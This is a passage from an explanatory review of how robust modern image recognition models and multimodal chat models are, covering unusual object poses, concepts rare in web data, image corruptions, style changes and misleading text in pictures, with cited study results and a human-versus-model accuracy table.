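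*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) disputes that the background causes most of CLIP's accuracy loss on CounterAnimal. Its method masks groups of related pixels and measures how CLIP's prediction changes, which shows whether the model was using the animal or its surroundings. By this measure, most of the loss came from changes in viewpoint and in the animal's size in the picture, and from confusion between similar species. Photographs of animals in unusual places often differ in these ways too, so sorting them by background alone cannot isolate the background's effect.

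### Objects in unusual poses

Changes in viewpoint were a problem for SIFT in 2004 and GoogLeNet in 2014, and they have remained a problem for longer than noise or blur. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, rendered 3D models of 17 objects, including a fire engine and a park bench, at many angles. All 38 networks they tested were less accurate than on nearly upright views, by 29.5 points on average. The best, a Noisy Student network, lost 14.5 points. Networks did worst when the object was turned by 90 degrees.

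Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) included people in a follow-up, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made 147 pictures of 51 objects on a plain background and gave viewers two possible names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Twenty-four people each saw a third of the pictures briefly, never the same object twice, with a burst of noise after each picture. Later they saw the same pictures again with no time limit. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

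| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

A Noisy Student network had misclassified nearly half of the rotated pictures, which biases the test against networks. On the rest, people were still almost always right, while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%.

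Networks scored about the same as people who had 40 milliseconds to look at each picture, but they misidentified different pictures. The networks misidentified a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, whereas people mostly got it right. With so little time, people had trouble with jellyfish, whose outline looks like a lampshade, but the networks recognised them from the pattern on the body. This fits the evidence that networks depend on local detail.

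Gemini's result means that current methods can handle unusual poses, but we can't tell from the experiment why Gemini succeeded. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a chat model can reconsider the picture after reading the two names, as people can, or that Google trained Gemini on different data. All these chat models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Some open-weight chat models still handled upside-down images poorly in 2026. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the pictures in a general set of visual questions for *VLM-RobustBench*. Turning the pictures upside down hurt performance more than 39 of the 42 graded kinds of damage did at their highest severity.

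### Concepts rare in web data

Web pretraining also moves some failures from rare poses to rare objects. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often the concepts in standard tests appear in the data that CLIP-style models train on, and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{acc} \approx a + b\log_{10} f$$

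Suppose, as a made-up example, that the slope $b$ is 8 points. Increasing the training images of a concept from 100 to 1,000 then adds 8 points of accuracy, and adding another 8 takes 9,000 more images. The main analysis left out concepts that never appeared in the training data. When the researchers added them back, accuracy on those concepts was much lower than on common ones.

The formula also fits Wiedemer and colleagues' results on new combinations of objects, because they used a geometric mean, and its logarithm is the ordinary average of the individual values' logarithms. Torralba and Efros had found the same diminishing returns with a few thousand photographs of cars.

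Household objects in poorer countries are a likely weak point for the same reason. A model learns what a stove looks like from the stoves that people photograph, upload and caption, and a three-stone cooking fire is probably rare among them. The benchmark scores above cannot reveal such a failure because none is split by country or income. Relabelling does not fix this either. Volkov and colleagues' annotators all came from Europe, and the team notes that the annotators were unfamiliar with some classes, such as the abaya.

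### Blur, style and misleading words

Most audits of chat models use questions about pictures instead of object naming, but they show which kinds of image damage still matter. Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of alteration, in 133 settings, to the pictures in 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. The nine open-weight models they tested answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly with clean pictures, and roughly 40% with no picture.

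How damaged a picture looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy the models lost. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild frosted-glass distortion lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the picture (changing its resolution) and from stretching it. For the worst-affected model, this loss removed 70% of the accuracy it gained from seeing the picture. Models lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 4% to 10% of the settings. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the audit cannot show how the strongest chat models would do.

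*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that draw boxes around objects named in words, and found that design mattered more than data for robustness to damaged images. After heavy pixelation, one transformer-based detector kept 84% of its accuracy and one convolutional detector kept 22%. Across the detectors, robustness to pixelation had a correlation of 0.68 with model size and only 0.35 with the size of the pretraining set. Tu and colleagues had found that CLIP's convolutional encoders were more stable than its transformer encoders on another set of corruptions. Design clearly matters for damaged images, but the evidence does not favour either transformers or convolutional networks.

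In *The Perceptual Observatory* (Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2025), blur and noise barely reduced accuracy at matching faces, but changes of style reduced it a lot. The test showed a chat model a celebrity's face and asked which of four pictures matched it, so guessing would score 25%. The 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 78% with unaltered pictures, 84% with blur, noise and similar changes, and 43% when an image generator had redrawn the face in another style. People scored above 95%. Matching faces is a different skill from naming objects, but the pattern is consistent with the trouble that models trained only on photographs have with renditions.

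Web-trained models can also be misled by text in images, a weakness that ImageNet networks mostly lacked because they could not read. Reading often helps, and Volkov and colleagues found that chat models were 9 to 16 points more accurate on objects that a viewer can identify only from visible text than on other images. Jia and colleagues tested models on 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name attached, such as a label reading "dog" on something else. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist tiny pixel changes scored only 31.6%. They also scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, so training against one kind of attack had made them worse at other things. SigLIP 2 was the most robust model on nearly every test.

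*From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal features for ones that contributed too much to confident predictions, and found over 220 failures. They came from text in the image, accidental visual cues, words with two meanings such as "crane", and compound names such as "Egyptian cat". CLIP was less affected by accidental cues than linear classifiers were, but much more affected by ambiguous names and text in the image. Larger versions of CLIP did better throughout.

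### Cured, or moved to rarer conditions?

There is good evidence that the strongest encoders, at least, have overcome the failures that ImageNet-C measures. The evidence is weaker for unusual poses and styles, but many of the tests that models still fail exaggerate the problem, because their makers searched for failures. Jia and colleagues used an algorithm that rewrote prompts for an image generator until the resulting pictures of animals fooled a classifier, and CLIP scored 38% on them. Every model tested on *ImageNet-D* (2024), another set of generated pictures, scored more than 16 points lower than on ImageNet. Anyone can assemble a set like this for any imperfect model, and the score does not show how often such pictures occur in practice.

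Accuracy falls less on pictures that nobody selected for difficulty. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had made by walking around ordinary objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost no accuracy. Such networks mostly handle the viewpoints that people film, but people rarely film a chair from below.

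The evidence that object recognition is still brittle comes from combinations of changes. When Abbas and Deny rotated an object about three axes and also changed its size, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 percentage points, and the best network was right 75% of the time. For most networks, multiplying the accuracies under each change alone predicted the accuracy under the combination. By that rule, a model that is 95% accurate under each of five changes would be right only 77% of the time when all five occur together. Each particular combination is rare, but a camera in a home or on a street will record many different ones.

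The second view therefore seems closer to the truth, though errors have not simply moved from some conditions to others, since the conditions that now cause them are much less common than the blur and ordinary clutter that ResNet-50 failed on. ObjectNet is the closest thing to a fair sample of awkward everyday photographs. Perception Encoder still misclassifies about a fifth of its images, and wrong labels probably account for only a small part of those errors.
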